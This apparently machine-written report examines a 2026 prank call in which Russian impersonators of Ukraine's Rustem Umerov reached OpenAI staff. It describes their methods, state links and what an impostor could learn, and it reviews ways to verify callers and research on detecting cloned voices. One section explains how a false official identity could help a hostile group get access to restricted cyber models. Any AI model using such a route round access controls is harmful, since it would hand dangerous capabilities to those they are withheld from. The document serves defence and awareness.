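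Matulionis was deceived during the call, but his staff raised the alarm after later checks. He insists that he disclosed nothing sensitive and joked that it might be useful to broadcast Lithuania's official position "directly into the ear" of its enemies. According to Nasha Niva's *Lithuanian President's Advisor Falls Victim to Russian Pranksters* (2026), he said on the call that Lithuania did not blame Ukraine for drones that entered its airspace, and that it planned to strengthen its air defences with help from Ukrainian specialists. The pranksters also claimed that he mentioned purchases of low-altitude radar and problems with coordination. If he did, those details would have interested Russian planners more than an official position.

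On 19 May, Matulionis warned of "very serious provocations" after Russia accused Lithuania of opening its airspace to Ukrainian drone strikes, according to LRT's *Lithuania warns of possible provocations after Russian drone allegations* (2026). It is not clear whether he had already received the call, but the pranksters were asking about an accusation that their government was making at the time.

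They also posed as Umerov in a call to Madis Roll, the Estonian president's security adviser. On 1 July, RT en Español's *Asesor presidencial estonio cae en una broma y ofrece ayuda a Kiev* (2026) reported in its headline that Roll had offered to help Ukraine attack St Petersburg. The quotation it published is much vaguer. Roll asked the caller to let him know if problems arose with "coordination", and RT added "of the attacks" in brackets. Estonia and Ukraine could have had other things to coordinate, such as keeping stray drones out of Estonian airspace.

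After the Lithuanians contacted Kyiv, Umerov warned on X that unknown people were sending fraudulent messages to Ukraine's international partners in his name. He said he contacted partners only through official channels, and asked anyone who got a suspicious message or call to check with his office. Kauno diena published the warning on 1 July, nearly three months before the earliest likely date of the OpenAI call. By then, news outlets in several countries had also reported that Vovan and Lexus were posing as Umerov.

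When the pair posed as Umerov to OpenAI, they had already revealed that they had used his identity in earlier calls. An internet search for his name and the word "prank" might have made the company cautious. The Baltic calls make it less surprising that Baker and Zier, who had also met Umerov, accepted the voice they heard, though the calls do not establish that the pair used a voice clone on OpenAI.

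### The emails behind the calls

Proofpoint, an American email security company, studied how the pair approach their targets and labelled them TA499, in which "TA" stands for "threat actor". *Don't Answer That! Russia-Aligned TA499 Beleaguers Targets with Video Call Requests*, which Proofpoint published in March 2023, describes their messages from 2021 and 2022. Powell had already taken the call by then, but the public did not yet know about it.

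The emails asked for information or a meeting and contained no malware, so software that looks for infected attachments would not have flagged them. The senders claimed to be from a Ukrainian embassy, the prime minister's office or parliament, and used plain subject lines such as "Prime Minister of Ukraine. Request". They often wrote to aides, who manage important people's diaries and may be reluctant to turn away a foreign government.

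Proofpoint found that the pair made their email addresses look official by registering domains and by opening ukr.net accounts with "embassy" in the address. One domain used the name of the Ukrainian member of parliament Oleksandr Merezhko, and another resembled the name of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 2021, when they posed as Leonid Volkov, chief of staff to the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, they used a domain that combined "navalny" with the ending ".team". The false address that reached the Fed two years later followed the same pattern.

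Vovan and Lexus chose their targets by following the news. In early 2021 they wrote to people who had recently condemned Navalny's arrest or backed a US congressional bill to punish Russia. A year later they pursued supporters of arms for Ukraine and of sanctions on the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline. After the invasion they added chief executives, celebrities and large donors to Ukrainian charities. When the head of the atomic energy agency spoke publicly about the danger at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, they sent emails in his name marked "URGENT".

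After OpenAI announced its agreement with Ukraine on 23 September 2026, it fitted this pattern closely. The announcement may have prompted the prank, but only if the pair began preparing after it. They described several weeks of arrangements, so if the call took place in late September, they must have started before the announcement.

The conversations also tend to begin seriously, with the impostor letting the target talk. When the target asks questions, he repeats the target's own views back to keep the conversation going. Once he has a useful statement, he moves on to jokes and tries to draw the target into something embarrassing. The pair then edit the recording for publication. The published parts of the OpenAI call match the serious stage, and the question about Musk and Starlink may have been a mild attempt to move on to the joking stage.

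Proofpoint saw no sign that the pair altered their voices with software. They relied on surprise and on targets who did not know the person being impersonated well. They sometimes wore heavy make-up on video. According to some reports, they imitated Volkov with a deepfake, an AI-generated likeness, but the pair said they had used a lookalike. These findings are from early 2023, when voice cloning was less advanced, so they are weak evidence of what the pair could do in 2026.

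The published calls can't show how often the pair succeed, because they release the conversations that worked, and failed attempts usually become known only if the target talks about them. In April 2021, Volkov revealed that the pair had tried to use his name to arrange a conference call with an important European security body, according to The Moscow Times' *Notorious Russian Pranksters Foiled in Latest Hoax* (2021). The failed attempt on Dorries is another example. If a secretary deletes an email from a supposed embassy, there is no public trace, so the pair may fail far more often than they succeed. The fourteen famous victims in Walker's database could be the result of dozens of attempts or thousands.

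### Evidence of links to the Russian state

Vovan and Lexus have always denied that the Russian government employs or directs them. Stolyarov told Meduza that admirers leaked phone numbers to them, and that Russia's security agencies were too bureaucratic to help. He also said that nobody paid them for pranks, although Kuznetsov acknowledged in the same interview that LifeNews, a pro-Kremlin Russian news outlet, had paid a small fee for an exclusive.

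Stolyarov said he would not prank Ramzan Kadyrov, the leader of Chechnya, because that would destabilise the country, and Kuznetsov said that only the president should decide about Kadyrov. Stolyarov also ruled out the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, because a prank on him would harm relations between Syria and Russia. That concern is closer to a diplomat's reasoning than a comedian's, though comedians might also avoid dangerous targets. Stolyarov's kitchen had portraits of Putin and of Vladislav Surkov, formerly one of Putin's chief political strategists.

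Kuznetsov said someone in the Kremlin might be collecting money for the pair's work without their knowledge. "Perhaps we have a supervisor in charge we don't know about," he said. He and Stolyarov joked about the security services throughout the interview, so his remark can't safely be read as a confession.

Several targets and governments have made claims of Russian state involvement that go beyond the evidence they published. Feygin, the lawyer who delivered the false letter to Savchenko, called the prank part of a special operation by Russian law enforcement, according to The Moscow Times' *Happy to Be a Weapon*. After the calls to Wallace and Patel, the British prime minister's spokesperson said that the Russian state "was responsible". Matulionis said Russian intelligence was behind the call to him, but presented this as his personal opinion. He argued that pranksters would not choose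 such a serious subject, but this argument is weak because Vovan and Lexus had been discussing wars and sanctions with politicians for years.

Britain may have had secret intelligence to support its statement, but outsiders have only the accusation and the denial. Ukraine lists both men in its War and Sanctions database, but it is at war with Russia and could reasonably list them for their propaganda alone. Proofpoint, which had examined their emails and internet domains, described them as aligned with the Russian state but wrote that the level of official support was "unknown".

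There is much stronger evidence that the state rewards them. *Pranked by the Kremlin*, an article Res Publica republished from EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's project against Russian disinformation, lists some of the rewards: their own show on the Kremlin-controlled channel NTV in 2016, later appearances on the state's Channel One, and in 2024 the Order of Friendship, a state decoration, for "strengthening peace, friendship, cooperation". The pair are also not neutral about the war, since their Telegram channel raises money for supplies to Russian troops at the front.

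Russian outlets use the calls to support the government's positions. In March 2026 the pair asked Greenland's foreign minister, Vivian Motzfeldt, whether Russia and China threatened the island, and a network of pro-Kremlin websites used the conversation to argue that Europe exaggerates the Russian threat. EUvsDisinfo considers the calls part of the Kremlin's influence operations. It is an EU project, and the EU is not neutral in this dispute, but the television contracts, the medal and the choice of targets are public record.

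Elena Milchanovska of the newspaper *Sobesednik* claimed in 2016 that she had posed as a Kremlin employee and recruited Stolyarov, who asked for 200,000 roubles per prank. She concluded that the pair had never worked for the Kremlin, since he had been so easy to fool. But Kuznetsov denied that the meeting had taken place and produced a recording in which she begged him not to reveal that the story was false, according to Global Voices' *The Awkward Story of How Russia's Top Pranksters Weren't Really Pranked* (2016). Her article is therefore not useful evidence for or against the pair's ties to the Kremlin.

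Walker offers a better reason for doubt, which is that other pranksters have reached national leaders without being suspected of having government help. In 2003 two radio presenters in Miami talked their way past several Cuban officials and reached Fidel Castro by posing as the Venezuelan president, Hugo Chávez. Reaching a president therefore doesn't prove that an intelligence agency helped. Walker also points out that neither possibility is comforting, because a hostile government can place false calls to leaders with some ease if the pair have state help, and almost anyone can if they don't.

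The evidence shows that the pair support Russian policy, avoid targets that would embarrass the Kremlin, and receive honours and publicity from the state, but it doesn't prove that Russian officials choose their targets or supply their contacts. Even if the pair are independent, they could share recordings with Russian officials before releasing them to the public.

The OpenAI call leaves the same uncertainty. Biddle noted that the pair's pranks often match Russian foreign policy, and this one did, since it concerned American technology for Ukraine's defence. The pair have not explained how they knew which Ukrainian official in San Francisco to approach. Inside information would have been most useful there, but they could also have found him the way Stolyarov described in 2016, by asking one minor contact after another until somebody mentioned his name.

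## What impersonation of officials can cost an AI company

No published evidence shows that Vovan and Lexus got a password, a document or access to a model from OpenAI. But they learned several things about its work with Ukraine that the company had not announced, and after 11 November anyone could learn them from the recording. An intelligence officer using the same false identity could have asked for much more.

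### What an impostor could want

The most valuable thing an impostor could get from OpenAI is probably access to a restricted model. The specialised models in Daybreak Red carry out most of the risky requests that ordinary models refuse, so a hacking group would gain more from one working account than from anything an official said on a call.

An impersonator would not get that account through conversation alone. OpenAI ties each approval to a specific organisation and workspace. Organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface must also connect from an approved internet address. Individuals must prove who they are. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI uses the verification service Persona to link a real person to an account, and a physical key protects later logins.

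These controls make a false identity more useful to people OpenAI would reject under their real names. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* reports that the company is also tightening its restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions. A Russian hacking group would therefore have a good reason to apply as a Ukrainian one.

Someone posing as a senior official could help with such an application by telling OpenAI that his government had set up a new cyber team, asking for quick approval, and naming an accomplice as the team's administrator. A hardware key would not expose the accomplice, because it proves only that the person logging in holds the key enrolled for that account. OpenAI's reviewers might still discover that the team did not exist, but a recommendation from the supposed Umerov would have made it look more legitimate. Nothing published suggests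 that the pranksters tried this.

Other information mainly helps with the next deception. A caller who knows which employee handles Ukraine's defence ministry can write to that employee and mention a recent conversation with Sasha Baker. Details of security measures help an attacker avoid the well-protected route and look for a weaker one. If he learns which systems Ukraine plans to test, he can exploit their flaws before the testers find them.

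An impostor may also want to change a decision. The fake Umerov could have made a reckless demand that left OpenAI less willing to grant a later, genuine request, or claimed that Kyiv no longer wanted something it badly needed. Publicity can have a similar effect, as the pranksters hoped. The prank may also harm real Ukrainian officials if OpenAI's staff hesitate over an urgent message during an attack.

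### How a prank differs from an intelligence operation

Pranksters need an audience, so they usually reveal the deception themselves. The target then knows what it said and to whom, and can warn the people it mentioned. A spy would rather keep the deception secret so they can contact the target again.

Baker offered to discuss the defence ministry's needs, and Caroline Zier suggested a presentation in Munich, which gave the false Umerov reasons to stay in contact. A spy in his place could have replied with a list of questions, asked for an introduction to another employee, or sent a supposed deputy to Munich. OpenAI might then have dealt for months with someone it believed was close to the head of Ukrainian intelligence.

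The distinction is less clear for Vovan and Lexus, who could have shared the recording privately before they published it. They also do not always stop after one conversation, as they showed when they tried to reach the American treasury secretary through the Federal Reserve. Publishing a call does not always make a false identity useless either, since they kept posing as Umerov after the Baltic calls became public.

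OpenAI began its inquiry before the recording came out, which probably limited how long anyone could have exploited the contact. The company has not said whether the supposed Umerov or his go-between wrote to it again after the call.

### What Russia could learn from the OpenAI call

The table compares the main disclosures with what OpenAI and others had made public before 11 November. The call probably took place after OpenAI announced the Daybreak agreement, but its exact date is unknown.

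| What the officials disclosed | Already public? | Possible use to Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian teams were using Daybreak Blue | Mostly. OpenAI had announced the access, but not that work had begun | Confirms that the tools were in use, without identifying the systems they protected |
| Ukraine might receive Daybreak Red | The tier was public, but Ukraine's possible access was not | A reason to exploit known flaws before more thorough tests begin |
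| Hardware keys could protect Ukrainian users | OpenAI's general requirements were public, but Ukraine's arrangements were not | A hint about which kinds of account theft might still work |
| A colleague in Washington had worked with Ukraine's Delta team | Not in OpenAI's announcement | A lead to a particular person |
| OpenAI had contacts with Ukraine's defence ministry | The announcement named only the Ministry of Digital Transformation | A sign of possible military cooperation |
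| OpenAI had spoken to the Pentagon about helping Ukraine | Not in OpenAI's announcement | A sign of American interest, with few details |
| People at OpenAI disagreed about offensive use | The policy was public, but this disagreement apparently was not | An opening for pressure on the company |
| Ukraine might present its experience in Munich | No | A believable subject for a later message |
| Baker's views on Trump and Musk | No | Quotations for propaganda |

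The remark about hardware keys is the easiest to check against public documents. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), published on 30 April, describes a setting that replaces passwords with physical keys or passkeys, which are login credentials stored on a device. The setting also disables account recovery by email and text message, because an attacker who controls someone's phone number could use it to get into the account. From 1 June, OpenAI required this setting for individuals using its most capable and permissive cyber models, and in September it began requiring hardware keys.

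Organisations could instead confirm that their own login system already resisted phishing, the use of false messages or websites to steal credentials. So a Russian hacker could not conclude from Zier's remark that Ukrainian accounts relied on passwords.

There is a good case that the call did little damage. The published excerpts contain no password, software flaw or name of a protected system. Wilkins's headline uses the phrase "military secrets", but the article identifies no classified information. Russian intelligence would have assumed that Ukraine wanted better AI and that OpenAI consulted the Pentagon. The pranksters would have had a strong reason to publish anything more sensitive, unless they preferred to pass it on privately.

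The argument for greater concern is that an adversary could combine small facts. Ben Crampton gave the colleague's city and previous work, which probably fit very few OpenAI employees, so a search of professional profiles might be enough to find the name. Russian intelligence could then message the colleague, posing as a former Delta teammate and mentioning the real contacts between OpenAI and the ministry. Glavcom quotes Crampton as confirming "certain contacts" (translated from Ukrainian), which would make this pretext more convincing.

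The disagreement over offensive use would help anyone trying to influence OpenAI, because a campaign against military work is more likely to succeed if some of the company's leaders already have doubts. Russia could already have known that AI companies argue about weapons, but Crampton confirmed that OpenAI was having that argument internally and that it concerned Ukraine.

Based on the public evidence, the harm was probably modest, and the most serious part was the lead to the Washington colleague. The colleague took no part in the call but may now face more convincing attempts at deception. OpenAI has not said whether it warned the colleague. The technical disclosures matter much less because OpenAI's website already described the tools and most of the protections.

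Ukraine may have lost something more sensitive before the call began, in the briefing that the go-between reportedly sent to the callers.

### Other officials whom impostors have imitated

Senator Ben Cardin, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had a similar call in September 2024. His office received an email in the name of Dmytro Kuleba, who had just stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister, and Cardin joined a Zoom call with a man who looked and sounded like Kuleba. According to a Senate security notice that American news outlets obtained, the impostor asked politically charged questions about the coming election and pressed Cardin on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia.

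Cardin thought the questions were out of character for Kuleba and ended the call. The State Department then confirmed that the caller was an impostor. He apparently wanted a quotable opinion on the war or the election, and there is no sign that he got one. His imitation was technically better than the OpenAI caller's, since he appeared on live video, but his questions still made Cardin suspicious.

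In May 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that someone was posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in messages and calls to senators, governors and business executives. Some recipients heard a voice that sounded like hers. The impostor asked one recipient for a list of people the president might pardon and asked another to transfer cash. Wiles told associates that somebody had hacked the contacts on her personal phone, which would explain how the impostor knew whom to approach. There is no public evidence that anyone sent money.

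*The Washington Post* reported a similar attempt that July, based on a State Department cable. Someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio had used the messaging app Signal to contact three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress. The display name was "Marco.Rubio@state.gov", which looks like an official email address, but Signal users can choose any display name. The impostor left voice messages for at least two of the five. According to the cable, he was probably after information or access to accounts. An American official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed.

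The FBI had described this method in a public warning on 15 May 2025. It said that since April, impostors had sent texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior American officials, often to other current or former officials. After friendly conversation, they proposed moving to another messaging platform and sent a link that could give them access to the target's account. They could then use the target's contacts to approach more people under a trusted name.

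In a second warning, in December 2025, the FBI traced the activity back to 2023 and said the impostors had asked for money, copies of passports, a login code that would let them copy the target's contact list, or an introduction to somebody the target knew. The San Francisco go-between had given Vovan and Lexus such an introduction, apparently without their needing a malicious link or a stolen account.

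Attackers who take over a real account do not need to imitate a voice. In February 2026, two German security agencies warned that people posing as Signal's support staff were contacting politicians, military officers, diplomats and journalists. The impostors asked for security codes or persuaded targets to scan a QR code that linked the account to another device. With full control of an account, they could message the victim's colleagues from a number those colleagues already trusted.

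The best-documented impersonations of a senior official in 2026 are still those of Umerov, first in the Baltic states and then at OpenAI. A Russian influence operation that OpenAI exposed in August instead used real experts' names for their reputations, which it could do without speaking to anyone. Brandt, in *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed group of experts based in Israel. Its website listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute. Much of the research on the site appeared to be copied and credited to the wrong people.

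### Documented attempts to deceive AI companies

The clearest earlier case at OpenAI involved ordinary phishing. In October 2024 the company reported that SweetSpecter, a group it believed to be based in China, had emailed OpenAI employees while pretending to be a ChatGPT user who needed help. The attachment contained malware that could have given the group control of an employee's computer. OpenAI said its security systems had stopped the emails before they reached company inboxes.

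The email security company Proofpoint had described the same campaign in May 2024. It counted fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation, which it did not name. Such a short list suggests that the attackers chose these people for their work. Together, the two reports are strong evidence that hackers have tried to deceive the staff of an AI laboratory, although neither established that the attempt succeeded.

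An attacker can also deceive a supplier. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that someone had stolen API users' names, email addresses and other details from Mixpanel, its web analytics provider. Mixpanel had detected a campaign of fraudulent text messages earlier that month. The attacker did not enter OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI warned customers that the stolen details could make phishing more convincing.

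False job applicants would be more dangerous if they succeeded, because employers give new staff accounts and equipment. In June 2025 OpenAI described people who used ChatGPT to apply for remote jobs under invented identities. Some researched ways to feed a prepared picture into a live video meeting, which might get them past an identity check. They also looked into tools that could hide their location and keep a remote connection to an employer's computer open. OpenAI's account of these tools does not establish that the applicants targeted AI companies.

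Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used its model Claude to get and keep jobs at large American technology companies. They used it to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and do the work. These schemes mainly earn wages for the North Korean government, so the workers may be more interested in a well-paid job than in an employer's secrets.

Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, wrote in December 2025 that the company had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024, and that such applicants increasingly sought jobs in AI and machine learning. Amazon develops AI models but is also a retailer and one of the world's largest employers, so the total does not show how many wanted to work on its models.

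In April 2025, CNBC reported a case at Pindrop, an American company whose software detects fake voices. During a video interview for an engineering job, a candidate's facial expressions did not quite match his words. He said he was in western Ukraine, but his internet address suggested he was thousands of kilometres to the east, near Russia's border with North Korea. Pindrop was unusually well equipped to notice, so other employers may have interviewed similar candidates without realising it.

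Impostors can also pose as recruiters to reach employees. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) mentions scammers who used ChatGPT to write fake recruitment messages. A researcher at an AI company might find an attractive job offer hard to ignore, but those scams targeted the public and are not evidence of a campaign against AI laboratories.

People who want a model's abilities may not need to deceive an employee. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. Anthropic said their aim was distillation, or training one model on another's answers. In a post listed on its *Security* news page on 30 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had also disrupted a coordinated distillation campaign. These cases show that outsiders will put great effort into gaining access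 to an AI company's models, but automated account fraud is a different problem from someone impersonating an official on a video call.

There is therefore strong evidence that attackers phish AI companies' staff, but weaker evidence that false applicants target these companies in particular. The Umerov call is the only well-documented case here in which someone impersonating an official reached an AI laboratory's senior staff. OpenAI's spokesperson said the same pranksters had targeted "other companies", but did not say whether any of those companies developed AI.

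One confirmed case is too few to estimate how often people impersonating officials fool AI companies. Companies have little reason to publicise a call that fooled their executives. If a spy had made the call to OpenAI and never released a recording, the company might not have discovered the deception.

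## How a company can check who is calling

OpenAI told Biddle that it had acted to prevent another such call but did not say what it had changed. The most useful change would take little effort. If someone at the company had looked up a number for Rustem Umerov's office independently and called to ask whether he wanted a meeting, the prank would probably have ended before the three officials joined the call. Other checks could have made the deception harder or reduced what the callers learned.

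### The sender's address

A request usually arrives as an email or a message, so staff can check the sender's address first. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) advises people to look for slight changes in names, phone numbers, web addresses and spelling, which takes a minute or two. Staff should compare the whole address or number. The Lithuanians who checked the false Umerov's number in May were first told it was genuine, though only the last four digits matched.

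An email from a government's own domain is fair evidence that the sender can use an account there. A private address is weaker evidence that the sender is not an official, since real officials sometimes use one, but it is a good reason to ask more questions.

The check fails when an impostor has taken over a real account, such as a minister's Signal account. *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), a joint warning by the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes a campaign that had broken into thousands of individual accounts. The hackers used the same methods as in the attacks on Signal users that German agencies had described in February. On 1 April, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2026) issued a similar warning about Russia-based attackers.

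This check could have helped OpenAI only if Ben Crampton sent the meeting link directly to the callers, because the go-between's address was probably genuine.

### The introduction and the call-back check

An introduction is evidence of someone's identity only if the introducer has checked it himself. OpenAI could have asked the go-between which number he had used to speak to Umerov and where he had got it.

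The FBI also advises people never to give an associate's contact details to someone they have met only online or by phone. If the go-between had followed this advice, the callers would have had to find another way to reach OpenAI.

A call-back check doesn't depend on the introducer. For a meeting with a foreign official, it could work like this:

1. An employee finds a number or address for the official's office without using anything from the request or from the person who forwarded it.
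2. The employee asks the office whether the official wants this meeting, on this subject.
3. The office says where to send the invitation, and the employee sends it only there.
4. If the office does not confirm, the company postpones the meeting.

The third step matters if the official really has asked for a meeting and an impostor is trying to take his place. The official's office would confirm the request, but the impostor could still get the link if the company sent it to the address in the impostor's email.

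Official advice supports checking a person's identity through a separate channel. The FBI tells people to find a phone number independently and call it, and the FBI and CISA recommend contacting the sender by another route before providing any information. NCSC's *Cyber security for high-risk individuals* (2024) suggests calling to verify who is behind an unknown account before accepting a message request. This is general advice for people whom hackers might target, so a company has to work out for itself how to apply it to meetings with ministers.

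The check proves that the official's office knows about the meeting and has chosen where the invitation should go, but someone in the office could still forward the link to another person, who would then speak on the call. The check might take an employee half an hour, but the reply could take a day because Kyiv is about ten hours ahead of San Francisco. An intelligence chief's staff might also refuse to discuss his schedule with a stranger. An employee under pressure could mistake that refusal for discreet confirmation, so the fourth step has to be a firm rule.

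If this check had reached Umerov's real staff, it would almost certainly have stopped the OpenAI call. The call had taken weeks to arrange, so a day's delay would hardly have mattered.

### The embassy or ministry

If the official's office does not answer, the company can ask a ministry it already works with or the embassy of the official's country to confirm who is calling. The US Treasury did this in 2023, after the Federal Reserve had failed to spot the caller impersonating Zelensky.

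An embassy can confirm that a person holds a post and usually knows how to reach his staff. It may not know about every meeting he arranges, particularly if he runs an intelligence service, so if it has no record of a meeting, the company has a reason to wait but not proof of fraud. The company should ask the embassy to contact the official's office, because a diplomat who answers from memory may confirm only that Umerov is a real official with an interest in technology.

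This route takes more time than calling the office directly, and more people learn about a meeting that may be confidential. It could also have failed in San Francisco, because the go-between was himself a Ukrainian official. An employee who asked "the Ukrainians" might have reached him, or a colleague who would ask him. OpenAI needed to contact someone who had not heard about the meeting from him.

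The embassy in Washington or the Ministry of Digital Transformation could probably have passed the question to Umerov's office.

### Questions at the start of the call

During the call, staff can ask something that only the right person should know. *The rising threat of vishing attacks and deepfakes*, by the British security company NCC Group, advises against questions with public answers, such as a person's job title or manager. In 2024 a Ferrari executive stopped a voice fake of the chief executive by asking about a book the real one had recommended. ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones* also mentions this attack.

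Sasha Baker or Caroline Zier could have asked about an unreported detail from an earlier meeting with the real Umerov. A correct answer would have been good but not conclusive evidence that the caller was Umerov, since other people had probably been in the room. A wrong answer would have been harder to interpret because a busy minister may forget a conversation from two years earlier.

A prearranged phrase avoids the problem of memory. The FBI recommends one for families, and a company could agree on one with an official's office by calling the number it has already confirmed. The phrase is useless if an impostor proposed it or can read the messages containing it.

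NCC Group also suggests a three-way video call with someone who knows the caller and can identify him. This would have helped OpenAI only if the third person knew Umerov well and had another way to reach him. Matulionis, the Lithuanian adviser, knew Umerov and still accepted the voice as his.

Companies that open bank accounts online often require a passport and a live video of the applicant's face. The Digital Identity Guidelines from NIST, the American standards agency, cover how to verify people who sign up for online services and later log in. They are better suited to checking an engineer who applies for Daybreak than a minister who joins a 17-minute conversation.

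Even if the caller had turned on his camera, live video would not have proved that he was Umerov. South China Morning Post's *Russia calling?* reports that a prankster impersonated a former American ambassador to Moscow in live video calls.

A personal question would probably have stopped the call if the officials had been prepared to hang up after a poor answer. Otherwise, they might have accepted an excuse, as they accepted the missing picture.

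### Limits on what staff may say

Some meetings will go ahead before anyone has confirmed the visitor's identity. In those meetings, a company can restrict its staff to information it has already published. This reduces what an impostor can learn, though it doesn't identify him.

Under this rule, the call would still have taken place, but the recording would have been much less interesting. The officials could not have mentioned the Washington colleague, the contacts with the Pentagon or the disagreement among OpenAI's leaders, though Crampton could have described Daybreak Red and the July principles.

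The main drawback of the rule is that it makes the first meeting less useful. A real Umerov would have wanted to know whom to contact about his defence ministry's needs, and he would have had to ask again later. Staff also have to remember the rule in friendly conversation, where answering a reasonable question feels natural. It works better if they decide beforehand what they can discuss and assign one of them to interrupt.

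Using a secure service is separate from checking who is calling. The NCSC advises people to keep sensitive information off messaging apps and to use services approved by their employer, according to ITPro's *Microsoft and NCSC issue alerts over hacker campaigns*. The Google meeting in Crampton's invitation may have met that standard. A secure service makes it harder for outsiders to listen, but it does not keep out an impostor who has been invited, as OpenAI had invited this one.

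### Reporting a suspicious call

The NCSC tells people to report suspicious messages to their IT support even if they have not clicked on anything. That advice suits this type of deception, because an employee who has not clicked on anything might think there is nothing to report. The FBI and CISA also recommend telling the organisation's security team quickly, and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center takes reports from the public.

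A useful report would include the original request, the addresses and numbers used, and what the employees said. The company should then tell the official who was impersonated, warn any colleague mentioned on the call, and stop further contact through the same channel. Most of this takes a few hours. Embarrassment is a larger obstacle than time, especially for senior staff, and a company that punishes people for being fooled will probably hear about fewer calls.

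Reporting an impostor can protect the next target, although it cannot stop the conversation that prompted the report. Lithuania's report to Kyiv, for example, led to Umerov's public warning in the summer.

### How well people recognise cloned voices and faces

Listeners can judge whether a machine produced a voice and whether it belongs to the person they expect. The second judgement was more important for OpenAI's officials, because checking for a machine-made voice doesn't expose a human mimic.

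Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested listeners with recordings of 220 American speakers and clones made by a commercial service. One group heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. The other heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. The clips averaged about five seconds.

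*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) used an online game in which players labelled clips as real or fake and then learned the answer. The game included fakes from 138 systems and produced 35,532 judgements. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) examined how listeners judge identity. They compared recordings of 100 public figures with other genuine recordings, clones and voices of different people.

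Two experiments used recorded video. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) asked participants to tell real videos from deepfakes. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (Arisoy, Huq and colleagues, 2026) showed each participant 104 silent clips and asked whether the person shown was the one named beforehand.

| Experiment | Size | Question | Fakes accepted | Genuine recordings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
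| Barrington and colleagues, identity | 304 listeners | Same person? | 83% (median listener) | 0% (median listener) |
| Barrington and colleagues, naturalness | 300 listeners | Real or AI? | 39% | 33% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 listeners | Real or fake? | 29% | 36% |
| Tang and Groh | 1,290 listeners | Same person? | 59% | 31% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 780 judgements | Real or fake? | 28% | 21% |
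| Arisoy and colleagues | 24 viewers | Is this the named person? | 27% | 12% |

The results vary because the experiments used different recordings and questions, but people made many mistakes in all of them. In Tang and Groh's experiment, listeners accepted a clone 59% of the time and a second genuine recording of the same speaker 69% of the time. A voice they accepted was therefore only slightly more likely to be genuine than cloned, if both were equally common. Listeners also mistook two different real people for the same person 26% of the time. The researchers had matched those speakers by accent, sex and age, so a human impostor with a naturally similar voice has a reasonable chance of being accepted without software.

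Knowing the person may not help much. Arisoy and colleagues found that viewers accepted 32% of manipulated clips of familiar celebrities, but 20% of those showing actors they had just been introduced to, and suggest overconfidence as one explanation. Viewers accepted fewer than 8% of lookalikes. Make-up could still work as a disguise, because these viewers were concentrating on a face and had an explicit question to answer about it.

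People's confidence is also a poor guide to whether a video is real. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* felt as sure of their judgments about deepfakes as about real videos, although they made more mistakes with the deepfakes.

The worst result comes from a very small test. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 clips of scam calls to 22 people, who labelled only 37.5% correctly, worse than if they had guessed at random. The AI voices did not imitate anyone in particular, so the test is weak evidence of whether listeners would recognise Umerov.

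Training people to spot AI voices has limited value. Müller and Choong's players got feedback after every answer, and were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds and 71% after more than fifteen. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses but did not improve their ability to tell AI voices from human ones.

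None of these tests reproduced a conversation with a minister the listener expected to meet. People on a real call can ask questions, which helps, but they are also thinking about what to say next and have a reason to believe the name on the screen. *Where extended reality and AI may take us* describes a live virtual-reality event at which two people swapped avatars. Many attendees didn't notice, even though the avatars they knew now had quite different voices and accents.

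### Detection software

Software can do much better than people under favourable conditions. The detector in Müller and Choong's experiment was right 94.5% of the time. It was their own system, and Müller also works for Resemble AI, a company that sells synthetic voices.

Detectors do worse on independent test material. For *ML-ITW* (2026), Li, Xue and colleagues collected about 28 hours of audio of 180 public figures from social media, in 14 languages. Eleven academic detectors had equal error rates of 40% to 50% on this collection, according to *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026). The equal error rate is a detector's error rate when it is set to miss fakes at the same rate as it flags real speech, so 50% is no better than guessing.

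The same paper reports that the best of eight commercial audio detectors was right 89% of the time on material that circulated in 2024. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports that nine of eleven downloadable detectors scored between 48% and 63% on modern voice clones. Each paper promotes a company's own detector, and that company has a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of free alternatives. But the figures agree with Li and colleagues' broader finding that detectors perform much worse outside the laboratory.

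Synthetic speech is also harder to detect in a live meeting. Most detectors analyse a complete recording, and researchers have paid less attention to speech that is still arriving, according to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026). These detectors also cannot expose a human mimic, because his voice is not synthetic.

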